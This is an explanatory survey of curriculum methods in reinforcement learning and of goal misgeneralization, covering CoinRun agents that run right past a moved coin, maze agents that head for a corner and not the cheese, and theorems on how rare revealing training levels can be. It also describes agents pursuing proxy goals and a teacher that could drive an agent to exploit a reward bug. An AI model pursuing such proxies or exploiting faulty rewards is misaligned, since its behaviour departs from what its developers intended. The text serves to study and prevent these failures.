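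Mead and colleagues try to recognize difficult levels from how the agent's predicted return changes during an attempt. Suppose the agent has to find a key and unlock a door to reach the goal. It predicts a return of 0.3 at the start and 0.8 after picking up the key, but then fails. If these predictions are accurate and the maze is deterministic, the best possible return must be at least 0.8, so the agent's regret is at least 0.5. Their score, maximised negative advantage (MNA), averages estimates of this kind over the attempt.

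Because the critic may be too optimistic about an impossible maze, the score is multiplied by zero if the agent has never solved the level. This removes impossible levels, but also solvable ones that the agent hasn't solved yet. If the agent succeeds on a level once in a hundred attempts, it has a 90 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row. The rule would then discard a level with a regret close to the maximum.

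PAIRED has a similar weakness. Its antagonist trains on the same mazes as the protagonist, so if neither has learned to use a key, both fail and the estimated regret is zero. Learnability is also zero for these mazes. Mead and colleagues found that PAIRED's agents did extremely poorly on test mazes that required a key.

They compared the scoring rules in three settings. The table gives the average success rate on hand-designed test levels over eight training runs.

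| Training method | Ordinary mazes | Mazes with a key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| PLR with PVL | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR with MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL with PVL | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| SFL | 88% | 68% | 2% |

On mazes with a key, PLR did worse than random levels when it used either of the older estimates, probably because it filled its store with levels where the agent can ignore the key. It did much better when it used MNA. In Sokoban, however, MNA lowered ACCEL's success rate from 51 to 21 per cent. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC works better there because a larger share of the solvable random levels are already difficult.

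SFL's poor result in Sokoban is harder to explain. Most random levels are impossible, so SFL has few useful ones to choose from, but PLR used the same random generator and did much better. One difference is that PLR can keep a rare solvable level for a long time, while SFL regularly replaces its whole collection.

Larger mazes make useful levels even rarer. When Mead and colleagues enlarged the key mazes from 13 by 13 squares to 21 by 21, the share of test levels solved by agents trained using PLR with MNA fell from 84 to 43 per cent. They then trained a generator that fills in each part of the maze only when the agent first sees it, which makes it easier to tell which of the generator's choices raised the score. Agents trained with this generator solved 80 per cent of the test levels at the larger size, but training took almost four times as long as with PLR.

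For ordinary mazes, a simple search program can filter out impossible levels much more easily by checking whether a path to the goal exists. Engineers rarely have such a check for a robot on difficult ground. Even if a maze passes this check, an agent that fails every attempt has no success to learn from and may need an easier version first. ACCEL's gradual edits can supply one, as long as small changes to a level lead to small changes in difficulty.

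### Questions that a language model always gets wrong

The same problem arises when developers train language models by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. In group-relative methods, the model writes several answers to the same question and a program scores each one. The training signal for answer i, called its advantage, is

(score of answer i − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

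If the answers are all wrong or all correct, every score equals the average, so the numerator is always zero. (Programs usually add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The question then adds computing time without changing the model, unless the developers also reward something else, such as the format of the answer.

The maze agents depend less strictly on a mix of successes and failures. Their critic can at first predict success on an impossible maze, so a failure still changes the policy until the critic learns to predict failure. A group-relative method has no critic and compares answers only with each other, so it gets no training signal when they all fail.

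Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p and writes eight answers. The chance that the group contains both right and wrong answers is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is 99 per cent when p is 0.5 but only 8 per cent when p is 0.01. The variance of a single right-or-wrong score is p(1 − p), so learnability measures how much the answers to a question tend to differ. Researchers have extended the score from mazes to language models. Mead and colleagues list *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) among the works that use it to select training tasks.

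Writing more answers per question helps when a question is hard but not impossible for the model. At a success rate of 1 per cent, writing 64 answers instead of eight raises the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers from 8 to 47 per cent, but takes eight times the computation. If the model has no chance of answering correctly, larger groups only waste computation.

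## A game agent that learned to run right instead of collecting the coin

Even when a generator supplies plenty of levels at a useful difficulty, pursuing the wrong goal may earn as much reward as pursuing the right one in all of them. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged monsters and jumped over pits, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

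The agent earned its reward only by collecting the coin, so the reward was not at fault, and neither was the physics. An early version of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues) called this an objective robustness failure. The 2022 revision adopted "goal misgeneralization", which is now the standard name. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) still uses CoinRun as its example of an agent that learns the wrong goal even though the intended one was correctly specified.

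### What the levels varied

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built CoinRun at OpenAI to test whether agents can play levels they have never seen, and described it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left and dies if it touches an obstacle. Each level lasts at most 1,000 steps. For each new level, a program picks one of three difficulty settings, which affects the number, length and height of sections and how often obstacles appear. A later version, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), also varies the backgrounds, crates and types of obstacle. Both versions put the coin at the far right.

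This variety does make agents more skilful. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on only 100 levels, the agents solved 99 per cent of those levels but 67 per cent of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, they solved 98 per cent of new ones. But these tests couldn't show whether the agents were heading for the coin or for the end of the level, because the coin was at the end of the new levels too. (The same researchers also made a harder game with coins scattered across platforms, where running right would not have been enough.)

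### What happened when the coin moved

Koch and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. The agent generally ignored the coin but sometimes ran into it by accident.

Agents that run right often collect the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.1 per cent of them. A program that chose at random between running right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.5 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and getting stuck less often. In one level, the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in plain view behind the agent.

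In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment at DeepMind with a different training algorithm and made the coin invisible. The agent's average reward hardly changed, which is strong evidence that it had not been steering towards the coin.

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of the time. Even at 2 per cent, the agents ran to the end without the coin much less often. A commenter on the team's blog post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), estimated from the graph that these failures had fallen to about a third. He also noticed that the agents died or got stuck more often. He suggested that they had perhaps learned that they needed to do more than run right but were not yet good enough to do it.

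Although only two per cent of levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent would have played many of them. The agents that Cobbe and colleagues trained on unlimited levels played about 2 million levels in 256 million steps, or about 128 steps per level. At that rate, 200 million steps would cover about 1.6 million episodes, roughly 31,000 of them with a randomly placed coin. An agent running right would have hit the coin anyway in many of those.

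Shah and colleagues placed the coin 80, 90 or 100 per cent of the way along each training level, with equal probability. The agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level, although it had never trained with one in the first four fifths. The training levels therefore didn't have to include every coin position in the test, as long as enough of them made collecting the coin different from running to the end.

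### The definition and its preconditions

Armstrong and colleagues write the definition compactly. Let π be the agent's policy, R the intended reward and R′ some other reward, and let π(R) be a policy that maximizes R. Goal misgeneralization occurs if

- on the training levels, π ≈ π(R′) ≈ π(R)
- on the test levels, π ≈ π(R′), which differs from π(R)

In CoinRun, R rewards collecting the coin and R′ rewards reaching the right-hand end. The definition excludes an agent that stops playing well. Langosco and colleagues call this a capability generalization failure, because the agent's skills do not carry over to the new situation. They illustrate it by changing the contrast of the game's images until the agent can no longer play properly.

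Koch and colleagues give two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. First, the training levels must be diverse enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new situations, since otherwise it tends to memorize sequences of actions. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended reward in training and stop correlating with it later.

The first precondition means that diversity can help cause the failure. An agent trained on 100 CoinRun levels fails a third of new levels even with the coin in its usual place, so moving the coin would reveal little about its goal. An agent trained on thousands of varied levels can reliably reach the wrong place. Extra variety in monsters and platforms improves its skills without making it any more likely to pursue the coin.

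The preconditions make the failure possible but not certain. Koch and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that are simpler than the intended goal, easier to predict, or rewarded more often along the way. In CoinRun, running right is simpler than collecting the coin because the agent only has to move in one direction and doesn't have to find the coin in the image.

To make "pursuing a goal" more precise, the team compared two explanations of an agent's path τ. One treats the path as an attempt to reach some goal, with occasional random moves, and averages its probability over many possible goals. The other treats it as the output of a simple rule that chooses each move from what is directly in front, and averages over many such rules. If both explanations start out equally likely, the probability that the path is goal-directed is

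P(goal-directed | τ) = p_agent(τ) / [p_agent(τ) + p_device(τ)]

In a small grid world, paths leading to the goal's old location scored above 99.9 per cent, and paths that mostly wandered at random scored about 7 per cent. The researchers scripted these paths themselves, so the test shows only that the measure can separate clear cases. They acknowledge that the measure quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and they did not apply it to CoinRun.

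*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls the team's definition semi-formal because it never specifies what counts as low reward. The omission matters because collecting 59 per cent of the coins may not sound low to a reader who doesn't know that running right blindly collects 55.5 per cent.

Shah and colleagues also require that the system could still do the intended task in the new situation, perhaps after a little extra training. Without this requirement, a robot that can no longer do its task but can do an easier one would count as having the wrong goal. Their definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally.

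### Cheese, corners and coloured objects

Koch and colleagues found the same failure in mazes. They trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they then put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner.

The researchers also placed the cheese at random within a top-right region, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. In the larger regions, the corner only roughly indicated where the cheese was, but agents could still learn to head for the corner. An agent can therefore learn a proxy even when it doesn't perfectly match the intended goal during training.

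In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of these agents, trained with the cheese in the top right five by five squares. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the top right corner split. It still reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. It was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after they accounted for walking distance.

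They conclude that the agent has several goals, which depend on the situation. A single rule of heading for the top right and turning aside for any nearby cheese might also explain much of this behaviour. That rule would have worked well in training, because the cheese was always near that corner.

Mini and colleagues also found that 11 of the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the agent's network marked the position of the cheese. Channels are grids of numbers that the network calculates from the image. When the researchers replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. They could often draw the agent towards a spot they chose by setting a single number in one channel to a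 high value. The network had therefore probably registered the cheese even when the agent walked past it.

In another maze experiment, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line placed at random, so it could not rely on location. They then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 tests, it chose the yellow gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had generalized by colour instead of shape. In the 2021 version of the experiment, the agent trained with a yellow gem, then chose between a yellow star and a red gem, and it also favoured colour.

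Ramanauskas and Şimşek, in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version and ran over 10 million test episodes. They concluded that the agents learn to detect the object through a single, arbitrary colour channel. For example, yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green light, so an agent that relies on the green channel would detect the yellow gem and miss the red line. Retraining with a different random seed could also change which object an agent preferred. A single trained agent is therefore weak evidence about which proxy a training method tends to produce.

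### Different proxies in the actor and the critic

Like the maze agents, the CoinRun agent had both a policy, or actor, and a critic. Koch and colleagues tested whether the critic had learned to value the coin even though the actor ignored it. They compared the critic's predictions of future reward on 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

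In training, the critic was correct to predict high value near the end of the level. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 0.1 per cent, so a coin 200 steps away is worth about 82 per cent as much as one within reach, and the character may die before getting there. The critic had learned to treat the end of the level as a sign that a reward was close, which was accurate until the coin was moved.

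The researchers then let the character pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, so an actor with the same goal should have stopped there or turned back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right. The actor had apparently learned to keep moving right, while the critic had learned to predict reward at the wall.

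This is possible because the actor doesn't use the critic's predictions when it chooses a move; those predictions only help adjust the actor during training. The character could never get past the wall in training, so the actor never learned to stop there. Koch and colleagues point out that an agent could therefore pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned to value the right one.

An earlier attempt by jbkjr and Langosco to find coin detectors inside a CoinRun network was less conclusive. One feature clearly responded to coins in ordinary levels, but when the coins were moved, several features responded to coins mixed with other objects. Jacob Hilton commented on their post that the network came from the original version of CoinRun and the test levels from the later one, so the images were less familiar to the network than the pair had intended. He still had no doubt that the agent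 was trying to reach the end of the level.

### Monsters, shields and short episodes

Shah and colleagues showed that the length of an episode can also hide the difference between two goals. Their agent moved around a 14-by-14 grid that started with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gained a point for each apple and lost a point when it collided with a monster without a shield. If it had a shield, the collision destroyed both the shield and the monster.

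The best strategy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone. The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then tested them all on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and they collected fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

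In the first 25 steps, there was nearly always a monster left, so collecting shields all the time worked about as well as collecting them only when necessary. Each agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, or 120 million episodes of 25 steps, but rarely encountered a grid with no monsters left, where the difference between the two goals would have mattered. The 100-step episodes used the same grid and objects but lasted long enough for the agent to reach that situation.

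The agents trained on short episodes failed only partially. They still collected apples, and their behaviour fell between the intended strategy and always preferring shields.

### Does "goal" explain more than "wrong feature"?

Machine learning researchers already called this kind of mistake learning a spurious correlation. For example, a classifier might learn to recognize wolves by the snow in the background. Shah and colleagues suggest that one could also say the classifier has the goal of detecting snow, but this adds little because its reliance on snow already explains its errors.

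The word "goal" is more useful when a system takes many actions in sequence. Someone who knows that the CoinRun agent is heading right can predict how it will deal with a monster, a pit or a wall it can walk through. But the prediction depends on how accurately the goal is described. "Reach the end of the level" fits the agent's behaviour in every ordinary level, and only the test with the wall showed that "keep moving right" fits better. For the coloured objects, "detects one colour channel" is more precise than any description of a goal.

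Koch and colleagues separate the two kinds of failure mainly because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one. In CoinRun, the agent loses only the coin. Another system that Shah and colleagues studied is a stronger example. Its agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully and kept losing points, scoring far worse than an agent moving at random.

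A researcher can check whether an agent is still capable by also scoring it on the proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this in later experiments and found that agents that scored poorly on the intended goal could still pursue the proxy well.

### Was the test fair?

The agent cannot tell from ordinary CoinRun levels whether the reward comes from touching the coin or from reaching the end. Someone who has played other video games would probably guess the coin, but the agent had no experience outside CoinRun. Koch and colleagues admit that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to identify the coin, but they argue that this ambiguity is the problem, because complex real tasks are also likely to contain proxies that match the reward throughout training. In the 2022 version, they add that the failure is unavoidable in CoinRun and the maze unless the learning algorithm happens to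 favour the intended goal.

This is a good answer if the experiment is about training data, because the experiment shows that 100,000 varied levels can leave the goal undetermined. It would be a poor test of whether agents learn the right goal when they have the evidence to do so.

The objection is weaker against the other experiments. When the cheese was placed in a larger region during training, it was often not in the corner. The monster agent received points for apples and never for shields. The agent that followed its partner could even observe its past rewards during the test, so it had evidence of its mistake while making it. But Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples provide little evidence of how often it happens by chance.

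Armstrong and colleagues tried to supply the missing information after training. Their program used 50 levels with moved coins and no rewards to produce two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person then chose between them from two images. After another 100,000 training steps with the chosen reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.7 per cent of new levels, up from 59.1 per cent. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, collected it in 65.4 per cent. The person's single choice was therefore quite useful, though the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The result is hard for others to check because the researchers' company keeps the algorithm proprietary.

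## How many revealing examples are enough: mice, cheese and rare levels

Armstrong and colleagues supplied the information missing from CoinRun after training. Engineers can also supply it during training, by including levels where the coin is away from the end. This helped in CoinRun, but Langosco and colleagues tested no share of such levels between zero and 2 per cent, so their results don't show how rare the levels can be and still help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied this question with two theorems and three sets of mazes.

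### Levels that separate two goals

A mouse in a maze earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. When the cheese is in the corner, for example, the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return under the intended goal. When the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse can do best on the proxy by running to the corner and staying there, but it earns nothing under the intended goal.

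The definition requires only one such policy, because another mouse might visit the corner and then go on to the cheese. Moving the cheese doesn't make a level distinguishing if walls seal the cheese off, because every policy then earns zero.

The researchers write α for the share of distinguishing levels in training and β for their share in deployment. The dangerous case is when α is close to zero and β is close to one, so the agent rarely meets a level that penalizes the proxy until deployment.

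### How an average can hide the wrong goal

Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses nothing on the other 99 per cent and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training rarely finds the exact best policy. If it stops at any policy within 0.02 of the best average return, it may stop at the one that always heads for the corner.

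Suppose that 95 per cent of deployment levels are distinguishing and that the mouse loses more than 0.8 on each. Its average loss across all deployment levels is then more than 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general version. If training is accurate only to within ε, and α is no larger than ε, then at least one policy within that tolerance pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment but falls more than βC short of the best return there. They prove only that such a policy exists. Many policies that go to the cheese are also within 0.02 of the best average, and the theorem can't be used to predict which policy training will find.

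Conversely, by the same arithmetic, a policy within ε of the best training average can lose at most ε/α, on average, on the distinguishing levels.

| Share of distinguishing levels | Largest average loss on them if training is accurate to 0.02 | If accurate to 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 1% | no limit | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | no limit | no limit |

More accurate training can therefore make up for rarer levels, at least when the distinguishing levels in deployment resemble those in training.

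### Why maximizing regret exposes the proxy

An automatic teacher that maximizes regret, which the researchers call an adversary, can change the proportions of the training levels. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of more than 0.8 on the distinguishing levels and zero on the rest, so the teacher would choose distinguishing levels. This would raise the mouse's average regret from less than 0.01 in ordinary training to more than 0.8, and the mouse could reduce it only by learning to find the cheese.

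Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's largest regret across levels is within ε of the smallest that any policy can achieve, its return in deployment is at most ε below the best possible, whatever the mix of levels. The mouse sees the whole maze, so one policy can act optimally in every level, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that loses at most ε of return on each level, and therefore on any mix of them. The proof doesn't depend on what the proxy is, so engineers don't have to identify it in advance.

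The comparison between the two theorems is uneven because ε measures something different in each. Coming within 0.02 of the best return on average is much easier than coming within 0.02 of it on the hardest maze. A training method that did the second would obviously rule out a mouse that ignores the cheese. The regret objective contributes a way to search for the levels where the policy fails.

The guarantee also weakens in realistic conditions. If the teacher finds levels whose regret is δ below the maximum, the possible loss in deployment grows to ε + δ. If the agent can't see the whole level, some regret may be unavoidable. In the T-shaped corridors that Beukman and colleagues described, no policy can get its worst-case regret below 1. The guarantee for the ordinary mazes then allows a loss of 1 + ε, which is meaningless when returns never exceed 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that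 a refinement like the one Beukman and colleagues proposed could address this.

### Three kinds of maze

The researchers tested the theory in three 13-by-13 grid worlds, with walls on about a quarter of the squares and a limit of 128 steps.

| Environment | Rewarded goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese placed at random |
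| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests |

Keys and Chests adapts an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, based on an idea of Matthew Barnett's. The agent needs a key for each chest but earns a reward only for opening chests. The original training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents usually gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although this only delayed the reward. The proxy here, collecting keys, is a means to the intended goal, unlike the corner, which only happens to be where the cheese is.

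Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing training levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0 and 100 per cent for comparison. They trained agents with domain randomization, with robust PLR, which replays stored high-regret levels, and with ACCEL, which also edits them. The two regret-based methods estimated regret in one of two ways. The practical estimate was the highest return achieved so far on the level minus the current policy's average return. The other replaced that highest return with the true maximum, which a program calculated by searching the maze. For Keys and Chests, the program had to compare 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests.

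With domain randomization, agents learned the intended goal only when about 10 per cent of training levels were distinguishing in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1 per cent in Cheese on a Dish. Below those shares, they pursued the proxy, though they still did well on non-distinguishing levels.

In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods worked when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret did best, working at every share above zero in all three environments. Each round of training ran 256 mazes for 128 steps, so 200 million steps took about 6,100 rounds. ACCEL generated roughly one new batch of mazes for each batch it trained on, or about 1.6 million mazes. At a share of 1 in 100,000, only about 16 of these would have been distinguishing, but ACCEL could store them and fill its collection with edited copies.

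The regret-based methods took about twice as long to run because they also had to score levels. But domain randomization didn't catch up even with extra training. In Cheese on a Dish, it trained for 1.5 billion steps and still did worse at the smallest shares than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

A teacher that minimized the return didn't help because, as Dennis and colleagues had explained, it tended to choose mazes that couldn't be solved. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese was unreachable in about 80 per cent of the teacher's stored mazes in most settings, compared with 18 per cent of ordinary non-distinguishing mazes. The agents did badly even when the cheese was in its usual place.

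### Why the percentages differ

Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of levels was enough to prevent the failure in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues claim only that it greatly improved the agents' behaviour and that raising the share helped further. They tried no smaller share above zero, so 2 per cent is not a threshold in the same sense as the 10 and 1 per cent in the mazes.

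There is also no fixed number of distinguishing levels that is always enough. When these made up 1 per cent of training levels, domain randomization trained on about 16,000 of them in both cheese environments. This was enough in the dish environment but not in the corner environment.

Training length also affects the result. In the dish experiment, with revealing levels at 0.1 per cent, agents trained by domain randomization gradually stopped pursuing the wrong goal when training continued past 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem, since longer training should bring the policy closer to the best average performance. At still smaller shares, the benefit of further training soon diminished.

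The results also depend on how easily the network can detect the proxy. The mouse sees the maze as a stack of grids, each marking where one kind of object is. In the main experiments, the researchers marked the cheese on one grid and the dish on six identical ones, which made the dish easier to learn. When they used a single grid for the dish, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares. Adding more grids made domain randomization much more likely to fail but hardly affected the regret-based methods. The 1 per cent figure therefore depends on the use of six grids for the dish.

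The amount of reward an agent loses by pursuing the proxy also varies. A mouse that stays in the corner loses all of it, but a mouse that collects too many keys may still open every chest later. The training algorithm discounted rewards by 0.1 per cent a step, so opening a chest 50 steps late reduces its value by only about 5 per cent. Collecting too many keys loses much reward mainly when the agent runs out of time, which may be one reason why Keys and Chests needed so many distinguishing levels.

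Distinguishing levels also differ in how far they separate the goals. Shah and colleagues placed coins in the last fifth of each level. These coins were never far from the end, but they were common, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. In a variant of Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the distinguishing levels rare and also confined the cheese in them to a square region around the corner. Domain randomization failed for every region size they tried, while the regret-based methods sometimes succeeded.

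Agents can do well on average and still fail in particular cases. The researchers tested individual trained agents in one maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions. The better methods handled more positions, but some agents still failed to reach the cheese in certain ones.

### Where the regret-based methods failed

Robust PLR can replay a level only if the generator has produced it, so it had no distinguishing levels to store when their share was zero. The main version of ACCEL failed in the same way. Its edits could move walls and the mouse's starting position but not the cheese, so it could copy a distinguishing level but not create one.

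The researchers then let one of the twelve edits to each level move the cheese anywhere. With this change and corresponding ones in the other environments, ACCEL prevented the failure even when the generator produced no distinguishing levels. But this result depends on an editor that can move the cheese, and an engineer who had thought of moving it could have randomized its position from the start. The method is more useful when a level has many adjustable features and the engineer doesn't know which will separate the goals.

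In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical regret estimate did worse than domain randomization. The estimate relies on the best return the agent has achieved, which is often too low when chests are scarce.

Suppose a level has ten keys and three chests, and the agent has never opened more than one chest there and now opens one on average. Its estimated regret is zero, although it could open two more. On a level with three keys and ten chests, it once opened three and now averages two, so its estimated regret is one. The teacher will choose the second level over the first, even though the second reveals little about the proxy. ACCEL then makes copies of the badly chosen levels, which may be why it did even worse than robust PLR. It did not have this problem when it used exact regret.

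The practical estimate worked better for the cheese, probably because a mouse heading for the corner sometimes reaches the cheese by accident. After one success, the estimate can show that the mouse usually does worse than it could. Without any success, both the highest return and the current return would be zero.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that choosing levels by learnability might also help, but they did not test it. This method could have the same problem, because learnability is zero on levels where the agent always fails.

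### When the reward is wrong in rare levels

Both the theory and the experiments assume that the reward is correct on the distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in practice, because designers can easily get the reward wrong in unusual situations.

For example, a designer who has only seen the cheese in the corner might save effort by rewarding the mouse whenever it triggers a sensor there. Moving the cheese would then reveal nothing, because a mouse that went to the corner would still receive the full reward and have zero regret.

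A teacher that maximizes regret could also make some faults worse. Suppose a programming error in 1 of every 100,000 levels gives a large reward for running into a wall. With domain randomization, the agent would hardly ever encounter the error. But an agent that doesn't exploit the error has high regret on that level, so the teacher would replay the level until the agent learned to run into the wall.

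The researchers expect their approach to become more effective as systems improve, because a more capable system should be better at finding levels with high regret. It would presumably also be better at finding faults in the reward. They suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels.

They also assume that engineers can train the agent on a distinguishing level once they find it. If no such level is available before deployment, they point to other approaches, such as having the agent detect unfamiliar situations and ask an expert.

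### Which goal an agent learns when training allows several

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to use an agent's training history to predict the goal it would learn. Theorems about which goals training permits don't make that prediction for a particular agent.

Their agents moved through small mazes towards an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. If every training maze contains only that object, an agent can earn the full reward by seeking red things, crosses or only red crosses.

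Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of each agent on a second object. This gave 108 agents with different training histories. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, including some with new colours and shapes, and ran 100 episodes per pair to see which object it reached first. For a second analysis, they trained 190 more agents, this time with an unrewarded distractor in some of the mazes.

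The agents' choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a score like a chess player's Elo rating, under which an agent should choose an object rated 200 points higher about 76 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's choices correctly predicted the favoured object in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs that were not near-ties.

Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. There were exceptions, such as an agent trained on red diamonds that strongly preferred red objects and only slightly preferred diamonds. Langosco and colleagues had found a preference for colour with different objects and a different network, so we can't expect agents to favour either feature in general.

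Agents also kept earlier goals after training on new ones. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still favoured blue objects and diamonds. If the two training objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the second object's new feature.

To explain these effects, Brown and Young built a simple model in which an object's value V is the sum of a value for its colour and one for its shape. If an agent can reach objects a and b, the predicted probability that it reaches a is

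exp(V_a) / [exp(V_a) + exp(V_b) + 1]

where the 1 represents reaching neither. When there is no distractor, training on a goal g until the values settle changes the value of any feature or object x by

(1/τ − V_g) × K(x, g) / K(g, g)

K measures how strongly training on one thing affects another, and 1/τ is the goal's value at the end of training. The model has 57 fitted numbers, shared by all the agents. The next table applies the rule to the published numbers, with every value starting at zero.

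| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

After training on red diamonds, the agent values red, so a red cross starts the second stage with a value of 0.60. The gap between V_g and 1/τ is then 0.83 instead of 1.43, and training on red crosses raises the value of crosses by 0.56 instead of 0.97. The value of crosses also starts lower, at −0.20, because training on red diamonds reduced it. Psychologists call a similar effect in animal learning "blocking". The trained agents showed the same pattern.

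Using only the training history, the model correctly predicted the favoured object in 87.71 per cent of pairs, again excluding near-ties. A version that considered only the last training stage was correct in 77.28 per cent. When the researchers removed the outcome of reaching neither object and rescaled the other two probabilities, accuracy fell to 79.03 per cent for the full model and 71.69 per cent for the last-stage version. A version that used both stages but ignored their order did almost as well as the full model, with 87.10 per cent before rescaling and 78.58 per cent after, so order mattered much less overall than in the red cross example.

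The researchers calculated these percentages on the same agents they used to fit the model. But the model's average error hardly rose on agents left out of the fitting, which suggests that it had not simply memorized the data. It was less accurate when they fitted it only to agents with one training stage and tested it on agents with two, though still much better than treating every outcome as equally likely.

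If blocking also occurs in other settings, distinguishing levels may be less effective when engineers add them late. A mouse that has already learned to go to the corner might learn less about the cheese from these levels than a mouse that sees them from the start. Neither Brown and Young nor Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this.

Brown and Young used one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two training stages. They also trained each agent with only one random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found that changing the seed could reverse an agent's preference between two objects, so chance may explain some differences between individual agents. Chance is less likely to explain patterns that Brown and Young found by averaging over many agents, such as the persistence of earlier goals.

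## Robot datasets that are varied overall but not in the combinations that matter

In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent had no way to tell whether the goal was to reach the coin or the end. Robot datasets can have the same problem even when every factor varies. A dataset may include many tasks and camera angles, but if each task appears from only one angle, a model can identify the task from the angle alone.

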